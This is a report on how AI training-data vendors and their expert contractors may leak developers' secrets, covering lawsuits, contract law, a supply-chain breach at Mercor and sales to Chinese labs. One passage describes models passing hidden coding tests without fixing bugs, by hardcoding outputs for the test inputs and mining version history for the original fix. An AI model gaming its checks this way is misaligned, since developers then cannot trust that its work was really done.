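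### Do pay cuts and cancelled projects cause leaks?

Many experts have reasons to be angry. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that requirements had grown, time limits had shrunk and pay had fallen as projects went on. One of Katya's later projects was almost identical to her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and required her to make the model fail. When Mercor closed its $21-an-hour project for Meta and offered the same job at $16, workers found that Mercor had deleted the support channels and blocked them from messaging each other directly. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and several other states.

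Contractors have taken some of these complaints to court. In the six months before Dzieza's article appeared in March 2026, workers filed three class actions accusing Mercor of treating employees as independent contractors. Others had already brought similar cases against Surge and Scale, and Scale was settling. Mercor replied that the work is project-based and can stop at any time, and that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

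The monitoring adds to the resentment. If Chris stopped typing for a few minutes, Insightful prompted him to say whether he had been working, and Mercor could dock his pay for time it classed as unproductive. A screenwriter called Mimi objected to losing money for going to the toilet or stretching a sore back. Moneywise reports that other contractors have complained of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle". Monitoring raises the chance of catching a leaker, but it may also make some contractors want to leak.

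How much anger raises the risk is much harder to say. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme published a study of 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged computer systems, and found that most of the culprits had a grievance about work. That sounds alarming for Mercor, but a study that starts with culprits can't show how many aggrieved people do nothing. Suppose that 80% of leakers have a grievance, that 60% of all contractors have one, and that 0.5% of all contractors leak. Then

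P(leak | grievance) = 0.8 × 0.5% / 0.6 ≈ 0.67%

Among contractors without a grievance, the figure is 0.2 × 0.5% / 0.4 = 0.25%. With these made-up percentages, an aggrieved contractor is about 2.7 times as likely to leak as one without a grievance, yet more than 99% of aggrieved contractors never do. Sabotage also differs from leaking because it harms the employer directly, whereas someone who sells or reuses rubrics may only want money or a better job. Scale's allegations against Ling concern a move to a competitor, with no suggestion of revenge.

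The workers in Dzieza's article mostly responded to bad treatment in ways other than leaking. They complained on unofficial Reddit forums that Mercor couldn't moderate, joined lawsuits, worked unpaid hours to keep up, or left. Some also spoke to a reporter, which can be a deliberate disclosure. The article mentions nobody who took material to a competitor, but that is weak evidence that nobody did, because few people would admit it even under a pseudonym.

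Ending a project abruptly may also limit what an angry worker can take. In the Hollywood writer's case, the Slack channels and shared documents disappeared within a couple of hours of the announcement. Mercor removed thousands of people from Slack when it ended the $21 project. Workers who decide to leak only after losing their jobs will often have lost access to the files too, though they can still leak what they remember.

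### Fear and its limits

Fear of punishment affects how experts behave. Most of the workers in Dzieza's article asked for pseudonyms for fear of retaliation. Mercor workers who find out who the client is must not tell even their colleagues. People are so worried about breaking confidentiality by accident that they invent new code names for projects that already have one, such as "Poe" for a project called "Raven". This suggests that the threat of losing a job makes people more careful about what they post, even though it is much less severe than a lawsuit.

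These workers most fear being cut off from work, a threat that doesn't depend on having a degree or licence. Generalists on the $16 project could lose their work just as quickly. So some of the deterrence that seems to come from hiring experts probably comes from how newer vendors run their platforms, and a developer could get that deterrence with crowdworkers too.

Professional standing should further deter people who have established careers, live where the developer can sue them, and do this work on the side. They have a lot to lose and can afford to turn down a bribe. For someone like the linguist or Katya, who depended on the platform and then lost the work, the effect is probably small, and a grievance may cancel it out. On the invented figures above, a vendor that turned a contented workforce into an entirely aggrieved one would have to deter about 63% of the resulting would-be leakers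 to bring leak risk back to its original level.

Experts are probably somewhat less likely than anonymous crowdworkers abroad to sell or publish files deliberately. The evidence for this is limited to their incentives, a few dozen interviews and a single lawsuit against a manager. Nobody has published leak rates for either group, so the difference could be near zero, or even reversed on a badly run project.

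## What happens when an expert also works for a competitor?

An expert can help a developer's rival without stealing anything, and sometimes without knowing it. People who move from one AI project to the next bring what they learned with them, and the new client is partly paying for that experience. Fear of punishment does little to prevent this, because the expert may not think they are doing anything improper.

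### Four ties to a rival

An expert may work for several vendors or developers at once, or hold a day job at a firm that competes with the developer or buys from it. The expert may also later take a job at a rival, or accept a consulting client that is really a foreign intelligence service.

Experts often take several projects at once, and vendors usually allow it. Mercor's *Contracts*, a guide for its workers, permits several hourly contracts at a time, up to a combined 80 hours a week. *Mercor Talent Marketplace Sample Job-Descriptions & Web-Screenshots* (2026) reproduces a Mercor listing for corporate lawyers that asks for at least 20 hours a week, so a lawyer could hold up to four such contracts. If Mercor had three equally large clients and assigned people at random, someone with two projects would have a two-in-three chance of working for rivals, and someone with four would have a 96%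 chance. The real odds are probably lower, since Mercor sets up separate teams for its most important customers.

An expert may not be able to tell whether a new client competes with an earlier one. Mercor has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网. A few days after Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it offered her another, in which she judged a chatbot's conversations with real users. Nobody had told her who the first client was, so she couldn't have known whether the second was its competitor.

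An expert who works on two competing projects at once probably carries over mostly working habits, such as a lawyer's knack for writing criteria that a model can't cheat. Copying files would also be easy with both projects on one computer, and Mercor's monitoring wouldn't always catch it. Mercor pays for some rubric work by the finished piece, and those contracts don't require Insightful, the monitoring program that takes screenshots.

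An expert who keeps a day job sees colleagues at the other firm every working day and could reveal a model's weaknesses to them in a casual remark. A tax specialist at a publisher that trains its own legal model, as Thomson Reuters does, might spend the evenings finding tax questions that a developer's model gets wrong. The publisher's own team would find a list of those questions useful. If the employer is instead a customer, such as a bank negotiating to buy an AI product, it would want to know before signing that the product misreads loan agreements.

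The two employers may also claim the same work. Many companies' contracts give them rights to whatever an employee invents in their line of business, and micro1, another data vendor, takes all rights to what its experts produce. The employee's company and micro1 might therefore both claim a rubric that the employee wrote at home.

The best-documented moves to a rival involve employees of technology companies, not data contractors. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in a dispute over consumer hardware. Apple alleges that one former employee kept a company laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of confidential files, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). Apple later alleged that at least 11 more people had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says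 Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

OpenAI countersued in November. It says 400 people have moved to it from Apple, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). If Apple is right about all 13 people, that is about 3% of those who moved. This is well above the 0.5% in the earlier invented example, but the 13 and the 400 both come from parties to a lawsuit, and an engineer who spent years at Apple had far more to take than someone who wrote rubrics for a month. OpenAI complains that Apple can accuse "virtually any" departing employee of theft, which Apple denies. Many of the people who changed jobs presumably told their new colleagues useful things without copying a file, but lawsuits tend to focus on downloads because, unlike conversations, they leave records.

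Foreign intelligence services also recruit people by offering them consulting work. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence. He had advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs. US prosecutors said about 90% came from American military and government staff with security clearances. Yeo passed the promising CVs to his handlers and paid some of the people he found to write reports.

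In another case, Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing in 2017. Xu asked for design information and a list of the files on the engineer's work computer only later, when the engineer was already cooperating with the FBI. A talk on a familiar subject feels harmless, and the person has already taken money when the requests become more specific. A training-data expert could give away a developer's priorities at the first meeting, before anyone asked for a document.

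No such approach to an AI data contractor seems to have become public. An expert would have trouble recognising one, because genuine recruitment in this business looks suspicious too. Katya first heard of Mercor through a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles, which led to an interview with a chatbot that asked her to turn her camera on. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the page. Once hired, she worked remotely for a client that her managers wouldn't name. An expert who has accepted all that from a real vendor may see nothing odd in a fake one. The client's country isn't a reliable warning sign either, since Mercor hopes to win Chinese AI developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

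### One engineer, two clients

Suppose an engineer designs coding environments for one developer in March and for its rival in June. Each environment contains a software project with a bug, a request to fix it, and hidden tests that determine whether the model earns a reward.

In March the engineer finds that the model sometimes passes the tests without fixing anything. It writes code that gives the right answer only for the inputs the tests use, or it searches the project's version history for the original programmer's fix. The engineer learns to vary the inputs and delete the history. The history search is publicly known, since researchers reported in September 2025 that models could find answers this way on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test.

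The engineer also learns how hard to make the tasks. In a common form of training, the model attempts each task several times, and training favours whatever the successful attempts did differently from the failed ones. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the task. With a chance q of success on each of eight independent attempts,

P(some succeed and some fail) = 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

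This is about 8% for a very hard task (q = 1%) and about 83% for a moderately hard one (q = 20%). So an engineer who has learned to write moderately hard tasks produces more than ten times as much useful practice as one who writes the same number of very hard tasks.

In June the engineer starts work for the rival and, from the first day, avoids the mistakes made in March. The engineer's sense of how hard a task is transfers less well, because the rival's model has different strengths and a task that was right for one model may be too easy for the other. The table shows what the engineer might bring to the second project and how American law would probably treat it.

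| What the engineer brings | Is a copied file necessary? | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at writing tests that a model can't cheat | No | General skill, free to use |
| The knowledge that models look for answers in version history | No | Public, free to use |
| The knowledge that the first developer's model often fails at database repairs | No, though a list would add detail | Probably a trade secret, even from memory |
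| The first developer's plan to buy thousands of tasks in one programming language | No | Probably a trade secret, even from memory |
| The hidden tests themselves | Usually, since there is too much to memorise | Probably a trade secret, and the vendor's contract forbids reuse |

An honest engineer would use the first two and keep quiet about the next two. But it is hard to write a good task while ignoring what one knows. If the rival asks for ideas and the engineer suggests database repairs, the engineer may not be sure whether the suggestion came from the first developer's failures or from ten years of repairing databases.

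How far the knowledge spreads also matters. If the engineer only writes better tasks, the rival gains one productive contractor, but if the engineer writes the guidelines for forty others, all forty improve. A vendor is quite likely to promote an experienced contractor to that role.

### Why developers can't simply forbid it

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Mercor are based, in most cases prohibits the obvious remedy, a contract that bars the engineer from working for a rival until the secrets are out of date. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it stops someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership.

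The California Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* in 2008. An accounting firm had barred a tax manager from working for certain former clients for 18 months after he left. The court struck down the restriction even though the firm argued that it was narrow and left him plenty of other clients. A state law that took effect in 2024 declares such terms unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed", although courts in other states may not apply it to, say, a doctor in Texas. Many other states enforce non-compete agreements that judges consider reasonable.

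A company in California can still forbid its employees to work for a competitor while it employs them. But most experts are contractors, and a ban on outside work makes a contractor look like an employee. Under the state's three-part test, a business must treat a worker as an employee unless it can show all of the following:

- it does not control how the person does the work
- the work falls outside the usual course of its business
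- the person customarily runs an independent business of the same kind

A demand for exclusivity is evidence against the first condition, because it is a form of control, and against the third, because someone who may serve only one client hardly runs an independent business. Vendors may already struggle with the second condition, since a firm that sells training data would have to explain why writing it isn't the firm's usual business, perhaps by describing itself as a marketplace. California exempts some licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, but it isn't clear that writing rubrics counts as practising their profession. The older test that applies to exempt professionals also looks mainly at control.

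A vendor that lost this argument would owe its California workers overtime, expenses and other benefits that contractors don't get. If it had misclassified them wilfully and as a regular practice, the state could add a penalty of $10,000 to $25,000 for each violation. For a hypothetical 3,000 workers, at one violation each, the penalties would total $30 million to $75 million. An exclusivity clause could also serve as evidence for the workers who have already sued Mercor, Surge and Scale over their status.

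Vendors therefore ask for less. According to its summary of its expert agreement, micro1 requires experts to confirm that they are "not currently employed by a foundational AI model company". This would exclude an OpenAI engineer with a second job, but not a contractor who writes rubrics for OpenAI through another vendor, or an employee of a bank or a legal publisher. micro1 also forbids experts from recruiting its employees or other contractors for their own benefit during the agreement and for a year afterwards, which protects its workforce more than its clients' secrets.

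Mercor's older two-year ban on working for companies it has introduced is stricter, but it is meant to protect Mercor from being cut out of its own deals. It covers work done "directly or indirectly, in a paid or unpaid capacity", unless Mercor consents in writing. In the example of the engineer, the clause would forbid taking a job with the first developer but would not stop work for a rival to which Mercor had made no introduction. Someone in Katya's position might not know which company to avoid.

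The two-year restriction probably wouldn't survive in California, because it closely resembles the one in *Edwards*. But the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that reasonable restrictions in deals between businesses can stand, so the outcome might depend on whether a judge regarded the contractor as a business or a worker. Mercor's current help pages list non-compete and exclusivity terms among those that recruits can read before they sign, but don't give the wording. A worker asked to sign such a restriction still has a reason to obey it, since few people would hire a lawyer to find out whether it is valid.

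Confidentiality rules also make it harder to check for conflicts. micro1's experts must keep secret both the client's identity and the existence of the agreement, so an expert who joins a second vendor and answers honestly when asked about other AI work would break that commitment. A developer that keeps its projects secret from rivals also prevents those rivals from noticing that they share a contractor with it.

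### What the law lets an expert remember

Without non-compete agreements, developers depend mostly on trade-secret law, which lets the engineer take the June job but forbids using the first developer's secrets there. American courts have long held that workers own their general skill and experience, including skill gained at an employer's expense, whereas a trade secret has to be specific information.

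In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State decided that a trade secret is equally protected whether someone takes it on paper or in their head. The case involved insurance agents who had left a firm and approached its clients, including one agent who used names he remembered. By the same reasoning, a contractor who recites a developer's list of model failures from memory has probably broken the law, just like one who emails it.

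The owner must first say what the secret is. In a California state court, a company has to identify it "with reasonable particularity" before demanding the other side's documents. "Our model fails when a repair touches two databases" might qualify, but "our contractor knows how to write good tasks" would not. A rival may also lawfully discover the same thing independently, so it can reply that any competent engineer would have thought of testing database repairs, and it may well be right.

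Robertson (2026), in *Proprietary AI data labels are often unprotected trade secrets*, interviewed Matthew Kohel, an intellectual property lawyer, about what companies can do in advance. Kohel recommends contracts that claim ownership of the data, the labels and annotations, and the framework behind them. He also advises companies to limit what each person can see and to log who opens sensitive files, which would help show a court that they took reasonable steps to protect their secrets. This advice should work well for rubrics and grading code. It doesn't help much with the engineer's suggestion about databases, because a company can own every document a contractor produces and still have no claim to the contractor's judgment.

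A developer might prefer to stop the move before anything leaks. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a US appeals court kept a former PepsiCo manager from starting work at the rival drinks maker Quaker for several months, because he couldn't have done the new job without drawing on PepsiCo's plans. Lawyers call this "inevitable disclosure", and it fits the engineer's situation fairly well. But a California appeals court rejected the doctrine in 2002 because it was in effect a non-compete agreement. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, judges can't block someone from taking a job, and any conditions they set on it must be based on evidence of a threat "and not merely on the information the person knows".

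So retained knowledge will often reach a rival, and the question is how much of it is confidential. A single figure for p, the chance that a given worker leaks, hides this, because reuse from memory is much more common than theft but usually gives away less each time. It is clearer to estimate it separately:

Loss from retained knowledge = N × m × s × r × V

Here m is the share of experts who go on to work for a rival, and r is the share of the confidential value they saw that they remember and use. In the earlier invented example, 100 experts each saw 5% of a project, and the expected loss was 2.5% of V. If 30% of them later work for a rival (m = 0.3), the loss from retained knowledge is 1.5 × r × V. At r = 1%, that is 1.5% of V, less than the original estimate. At r = 10%, it is 15% of V, six times the original estimate. The two estimates are equal when r is about 1.7%.

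Nobody has measured r, and the formula exaggerates the loss if all thirty people remember the same useful fact. But it doesn't seem hard for a specialist who worked on a project for months to remember a sixtieth of what was valuable. For someone who only ranked chatbot answers, r would be close to zero. Retained knowledge may therefore be the leak route where experts differ most from the earlier crowdworkers, and it doesn't require dishonesty.

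### Secrets that travel the other way

Experts also bring their ordinary employers' secrets to AI developers. This is partly by design, since Mercor recruits people from banks and law firms for what they remember. When TechCrunch reported on this in October 2025, Mercor's CEO, Brendan Foody, replied that the company tells contractors not to upload documents from former employers, but conceded that on such a busy platform some might sometimes do so. American law largely supports Mercor's view that know-how belongs to the employee, but it doesn't extend that to a client list or an unannounced merger.

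TechCrunch also pointed to an unusual Mercor advertisement, *OSS Contributors (CTO / Founders)*, for current or former founders and chief technology officers who could open a company's private, working code to an AI developer. Those hired would choose suitable parts of the code, remove passwords and personal data, and build tests from the rest. Applicants had to have the legal authority to license the code. The developer would get read-only access and could use the code only for testing models unless both sides agreed in writing to allow training.

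A founder who has the authority to license a company's code isn't leaking anything by doing so. The word "former" in the advertisement is more doubtful, because a company normally owns its code and a chief technology officer who has left can rarely license it, even if their old password still works. Even current founders may need their board's agreement. The leak risk therefore depends heavily on how carefully Mercor checks each person's authority.

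The permission to train would be revocable, but it isn't obvious how revoking it would work after training. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door When Data Is Fed* (2026), an article on how companies lose secrets to AI tools, argues that information can't reliably be removed from most large language models. The startup could stop the developer from using its code again, but couldn't be sure that the model no longer contained information from that code.

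Mercor has also advertised for finance documents. *Mercor Talent Marketplace Sample Job-Descriptions & Web-Screenshots* reproduces a May 2026 listing in which Mercor asks applicants for a real Word file, such as a credit memo, an audit report or a board update. Mercor refuses documents written with AI help and gives priority to those with charts and a detailed method. Applicants must have created the material themselves and have the right to share it, and no current or former employer may own it.

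The rule against employers' documents is clear, but the request is for a kind of document that employers usually own, so few people can have many that meet both sets of conditions. Under American copyright law, an employer normally owns what its employees write as part of their job, and anyone who wrote an audit report almost certainly did so for an employer or a client. A self-employed analyst might own an old investment memo, and a founder might be free to share an update from a company that has closed, but a typical banker would own nothing on the list.

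OpenAI's request for files from contractors' past jobs raises a similar problem. Wired reported in January 2026 that the vendor Handshake was also involved, and that the ChatGPT tool for removing confidential details was called "Superstar Scrubbing". OpenAI declined to comment. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that a developer requesting such files takes a great risk because it trusts contractors to decide what is confidential.

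It can be hard for a contractor to decide what to remove from a former employer's document. Removing the names from a company valuation leaves the method and assumptions, which may be what a competitor would pay for. A contractor who pasted the original into a chatbot to ask what to remove would already have disclosed it. The contractor is also unlikely to ask the people who could answer best, such as the former employer's lawyers.

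An employer could sue the contractor, and also the developer if it knew or should have known that it was receiving stolen secrets. A written rule against such material gives the developer evidence for its defence. Some vendors try to pass legal costs on to workers. DeleteMe, a privacy company, summarises the terms of Scale's Outlier platform as making workers cover Outlier's legal costs if their work leads to a claim, including a confidentiality claim. A worker who earned a few hundred dollars from an upload could not pay such a bill, but the clause might still scare them.

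It isn't known how much employers' material has reached developers in this way. At least seven class actions followed the breach at Mercor. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, the plaintiffs claim, among other things, that client models were trained on material that may belong to others. No court appears to have ruled on that claim.

### Are these workers more likely to leak?

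A contractor who uploads a former employer's documents despite promising to keep them confidential has shown some willingness to break confidences. A developer might reasonably wonder what will happen to its own documents when the contractor moves on. But people often do what the person paying them asks, so how much the upload reveals about the contractor depends on what the buyer asked for.

Suppose that 10% of contractors have few scruples about confidentiality, and that 80% of this group would upload an employer's secret file if they thought it would help them get work. If the buyer clearly forbids such files and rejects them, perhaps 2% of the other contractors would upload one anyway, by mistake. Then

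P(few scruples | upload) = 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 82%

Suppose the buyer asks for real files from past jobs, offers good money and leaves contractors to work out what is confidential. If 30% of ordinary contractors go along, the figure falls to about 23%. The upload is then weak evidence about the person, because so many scrupulous people have done the same thing. Kohel likewise told Robertson that, in his experience, a lot of trade-secret loss comes from employees who are careless or don't know the rules.

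The more permissive request does more damage overall, even though each upload is less revealing. In the invented example, 35% of contractors upload something they shouldn't, compared with about 10% under the strict rule. The permissive request may also affect how contractors behave later. Someone who has seen a developer accept a bank's spreadsheet with the names removed may conclude that this is normal in the industry, and see little harm in giving a rival the developer's rubric with the names removed. No study seems to have tested whether contractors reason this way.

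Other contractors share only general know-how. A banker might teach a model how to value a company but refuse to upload the bank's own valuations. That refusal is some evidence that the banker will also protect the developer's secrets. Unfortunately, an application that starts by asking for a real work document tends to exclude such people. The banker has nothing to submit, and the place may go to an applicant who was less careful about who owned the file.

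## What risk do the recruiting firms themselves add?

A developer could lose its secrets through its data vendor even if its experts never leaked anything. The vendor knows what the client has ordered and often holds the finished work. It usually sells to the client's competitors as well, so a single breach might expose material from several developers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with younger companies such as Thinking Machines Lab, according to 茄子. Surge works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), an interview with Surge's founder.

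A recruiting firm with several large clients can keep a pool of radiologists or tax lawyers that no single client would use all year. But when competitors share a firm, they depend on it to keep their information separate.

### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025 Meta completed a $14.3 billion investment that gave it 49% of Scale, according to Claims Journal. Scale had long been the best-known vendor, and its customers included several of Meta's competitors. As part of the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and several colleagues went to work for Meta, Axios reports.

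Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because rival developers worried about strategic and technical leaks. OpenAI also phased out its work with Scale.

Nobody seems to have shown that Meta learned a competitor's secrets this way. Buying 49% of a company doesn't by itself entitle the buyer to read customers' files, and Scale's contracts presumably forbade sharing them. But Wang had run a firm that took orders from Google and OpenAI, so he probably knew roughly what each was buying, and he would still have known it when he joined Meta. The head of a vendor may remember something about all the largest projects, not just part of one, as an expert who changes clients would.

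Customers who left Scale stopped giving it new secrets, but they couldn't recover the old ones, and they gave the new ones to other vendors. OpenAI turned to Mercor for specialised data and within a year was investigating a breach there. In *Scale AI versus Mercor*, Combs mentions reports that even Meta was unimpressed with Scale's services and started using its competitors.

### Documents that anyone could open

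That June, Business Insider also reported that Scale kept client documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Reporters viewed thousands of pages across 85 documents about work for Google, Meta and xAI. Some were marked "confidential", including instruction manuals for improving Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Scale said it was investigating, and it disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages.

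Anyone with a link could open these files, so they could have leaked without a break-in or a disloyal worker. A contractor only had to forward a link by mistake or keep it after leaving. There is no public sign that a competitor read the files, but an open link leaves few traces of who has used it.

Open links also undermine the assumption, in the hypothetical comparison of crowdworkers and experts, that each crowdworker sees only a thousandth of a project. If the instructions for one task link to those for others, anyone on the project may be able to read most of them. Google dropped the name Bard in early 2024, so at least some of this material dates from before the biggest growth in expert work.

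### One manager and a hundred documents

On 3 September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, the former manager it accuses of taking more than 100 confidential documents. Scale claims that Mercor recruited Ling to win more business from one large client, "Customer A" in the complaint, and that a significant portion of the documents concerned that client. Scale also alleges that, while still working there, Ling met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, and contacted the client on Mercor's behalf.

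Mercor co-founder Surya Midha replied that the company had "no interest in any of Scale's trade secrets". He said Ling had told Mercor about "old documents" in a personal drive, which Mercor had never opened and was now investigating. Six days earlier, Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy them. Scale objected that this would destroy key evidence, according to Axios. It is unclear whether the case has been resolved.

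Both sides agree that documents from Scale were in the personal account of someone who worked for Mercor. They disagree about how the files got there and whether Mercor benefited from them. The customer may not have lost much, since Mercor was apparently already working for it. But a manager who moved to a competing developer could take the same kind of files.

A manager in charge of an account can also see far more than any expert who works on it. In the earlier invented example, the expected loss from a hundred experts was 2.5% of V. Five managers who could each open the whole project would add another 2.5% of V, even if each was no more likely to leak than an expert.

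### How thieves got into Mercor

In March 2026 thieves broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free library for connecting applications to AI models. *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), an investigation by the security company Datadog, traces the attack back to Trivy, a tool that companies use to scan their own software for security holes. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a tampered version of Trivy that copied passwords and access keys from the systems that ran it. TeamPCP used stolen keys to tamper with other software, which collected more keys.

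The group reached LiteLLM on 24 March. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the group had obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials through the Trivy attack and used them to publish two malicious versions of the library. One version ran its hidden code when an application used a particular part of LiteLLM, and the other ran it whenever Python started on the computer, even if LiteLLM wasn't in use. The code gathered passwords, cloud keys and database credentials, encrypted them and sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own. It also installed a program that kept checking for further instructions.

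The malicious versions of LiteLLM must have been out by 24 March, because Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, wrote that day that the Python package index had already quarantined LiteLLM. The Next Web dates them to 27 March, but Datadog's timeline shows that TeamPCP attacked a different package, telnyx, on that day.

Estimates of how long the malicious versions were available range from about 40 minutes to a few hours. Programmers download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month. At an even rate, that comes to about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 400,000 in three hours, although many of those would have been older, clean versions.

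Mercor was among the victims. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, acknowledges that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked" the activity, but by those dates the intruder could have had access for almost a week. On 30 March, according to Kannegieter, a group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. It isn't clear whether Mercor had already found the intruder or learned of the theft from the group's claim. Mercor has since introduced round-the-clock monitoring by specialists, which suggests that it didn't have such a service in March, or at least not the same one.

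The name Lapsus$ may not identify the attacker. It once belonged to an extortion gang, but WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* quotes researchers who say that many criminals now borrow it and that the attacker was probably TeamPCP or someone connected to the group. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, told WIRED that TeamPCP is "definitely financially motivated". For the developers, this could be worse than a theft by spies, because a criminal may sell the material to any buyer, while a spy would probably pass it to one government.

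### What did the thieves take?

The Next Web reports that the thieves claimed to have a 211-gigabyte user database, 939 gigabytes of source code, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. They published samples that seemed to include Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Nolan. On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that its investigation was complete and gave a much milder account.

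| Material | What others have claimed | What Mercor says |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' personal data | Records of more than 40,000 people, some with Social Security numbers | The breach affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts, and there is no evidence of fraud |
| Clients' information | Datasets and details of secret projects, according to unconfirmed reports online | The impact was "very limited", because many customers work on their own platforms |
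| Source code | 939 gigabytes | Its public notice doesn't mention source code |
| Employees' data | No specific claim | The breach didn't affect any |

The two accounts of the personal data could both be accurate, because 40,000 people are only 0.8% of five million but more than the roughly 30,000 whom Mercor was reportedly paying at the time. The 40,000 figure may also be wrong, since it comes from a lawsuit filed on 1 April, long before Mercor finished its investigation.

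Much less is known about the clients' material. Mercor says it gave each customer the findings that concerned it, but it hasn't published them. The size of the theft is almost no guide to how many rubrics were taken, because rubrics take up very little space. The 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, would fit into about 7 megabytes if each were 150 characters long, and a 211-gigabyte database has room for about 29,000 collections of that size. So although about 70% of what the thieves claimed to have was video and identity documents, the rest could still include many rubrics.

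To estimate the loss, an outsider would need to know whether the database held tasks and rubrics or only user accounts, which clients they belonged to, whether the source code included the graders for any training environments, and whether anyone bought the data. None of this is public. WIRED reported that it was unclear whether the exposed material would meaningfully help a competitor.

The asking price is only a weak clue. Kannegieter reports that the thieves allegedly wanted $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, when Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. The price was about 16 hours of contractors' pay. If the files covered a substantial share of Mercor's projects, a buyer would pay a tiny fraction of what the files had cost to make.

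But the low price might also mean that the files contained little training material, since thieves who thought they had OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans might have asked for more. They may not have known what a good rubric is worth, though. The price would also tend to be lower because they could sell the same files several times, and because any established company that bought them would be taking a serious legal risk.

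### What did the breach cost Mercor?

Within days, Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. One of the affected projects, Chordus, taught models to check their answers against several websites. Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, and a project lead on Chordus told them only that Mercor was "currently reassessing the project scope". They had lost work because of a leak in which they played no part. (The public knows what Chordus was for because WIRED saw Mercor's internal conversations, so the news coverage of the breach relied on a smaller leak.)

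OpenAI kept its projects going but investigated how the breach might have exposed its training data. It said the incident had not affected its users' data. Anthropic did not immediately respond to WIRED.

Meta later ended its work with Mercor altogether and said the decision was part of its security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", though Mercor may not have counted Meta as a frontier lab at the time.

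Mercor kept growing without Meta. Its revenue averaged about $102 million a month over the first half of 2026 and reached about $167 million in June. Dina reports that by July Mercor was already discussing the doubled valuation it got in November. Mercor's penalty for losing control of its data was apparently one large customer and some legal bills, which gives other vendors less reason to spend heavily on security than one might hope.

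OpenAI kept working with Mercor, and it presumably knows what Mercor found out about OpenAI's files. Its decision to stay may be the best public sign that the damage was limited. But a developer that relied on Mercor for a model already in training might have stayed even after a serious loss, particularly if it had just left Scale.

The lawsuits against Mercor cover more than the breach. Teiss reports that plaintiffs accuse the company of monitoring contractors, sharing data with clients, and using interview recordings to train AI systems without properly telling people. Some also question how it handled background checks. Mercor denies the allegations, calls them speculative, and says it complies with the law. The plaintiffs seem to be contractors, not developers. A developer might have lost something much more valuable than personal details, but suing would require it to describe its secrets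 to a court and admit that a thief might have them.

The stolen personal data could also cause further leaks. An impostor with a specialist's identity document, Social Security number and interview video would have much of what they need to join another vendor in that person's name. An intelligence service could use the same files, which include CVs, to find people who have worked on AI projects and offer them consulting work.

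### Selling to Chinese developers

A vendor can also help a client's competitors openly, by taking them on as customers. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the figure came from two data entrepreneurs who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is rough. People's Daily's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) relays a New York Post report that four major vendors work for both Chinese and American developers. Michael McCaul, a former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned the vendors to stop working for Chinese developers if they want US government contracts.

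On 11 November ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, to work for Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises the investigation and notes that the evidence was stronger for some companies than for others. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Separately, the research firm SemiAnalysis said it believed that Surge had sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

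Mercor appears to want more of this business. In November The Information reported that it planned to open an office in Asia in 2027.

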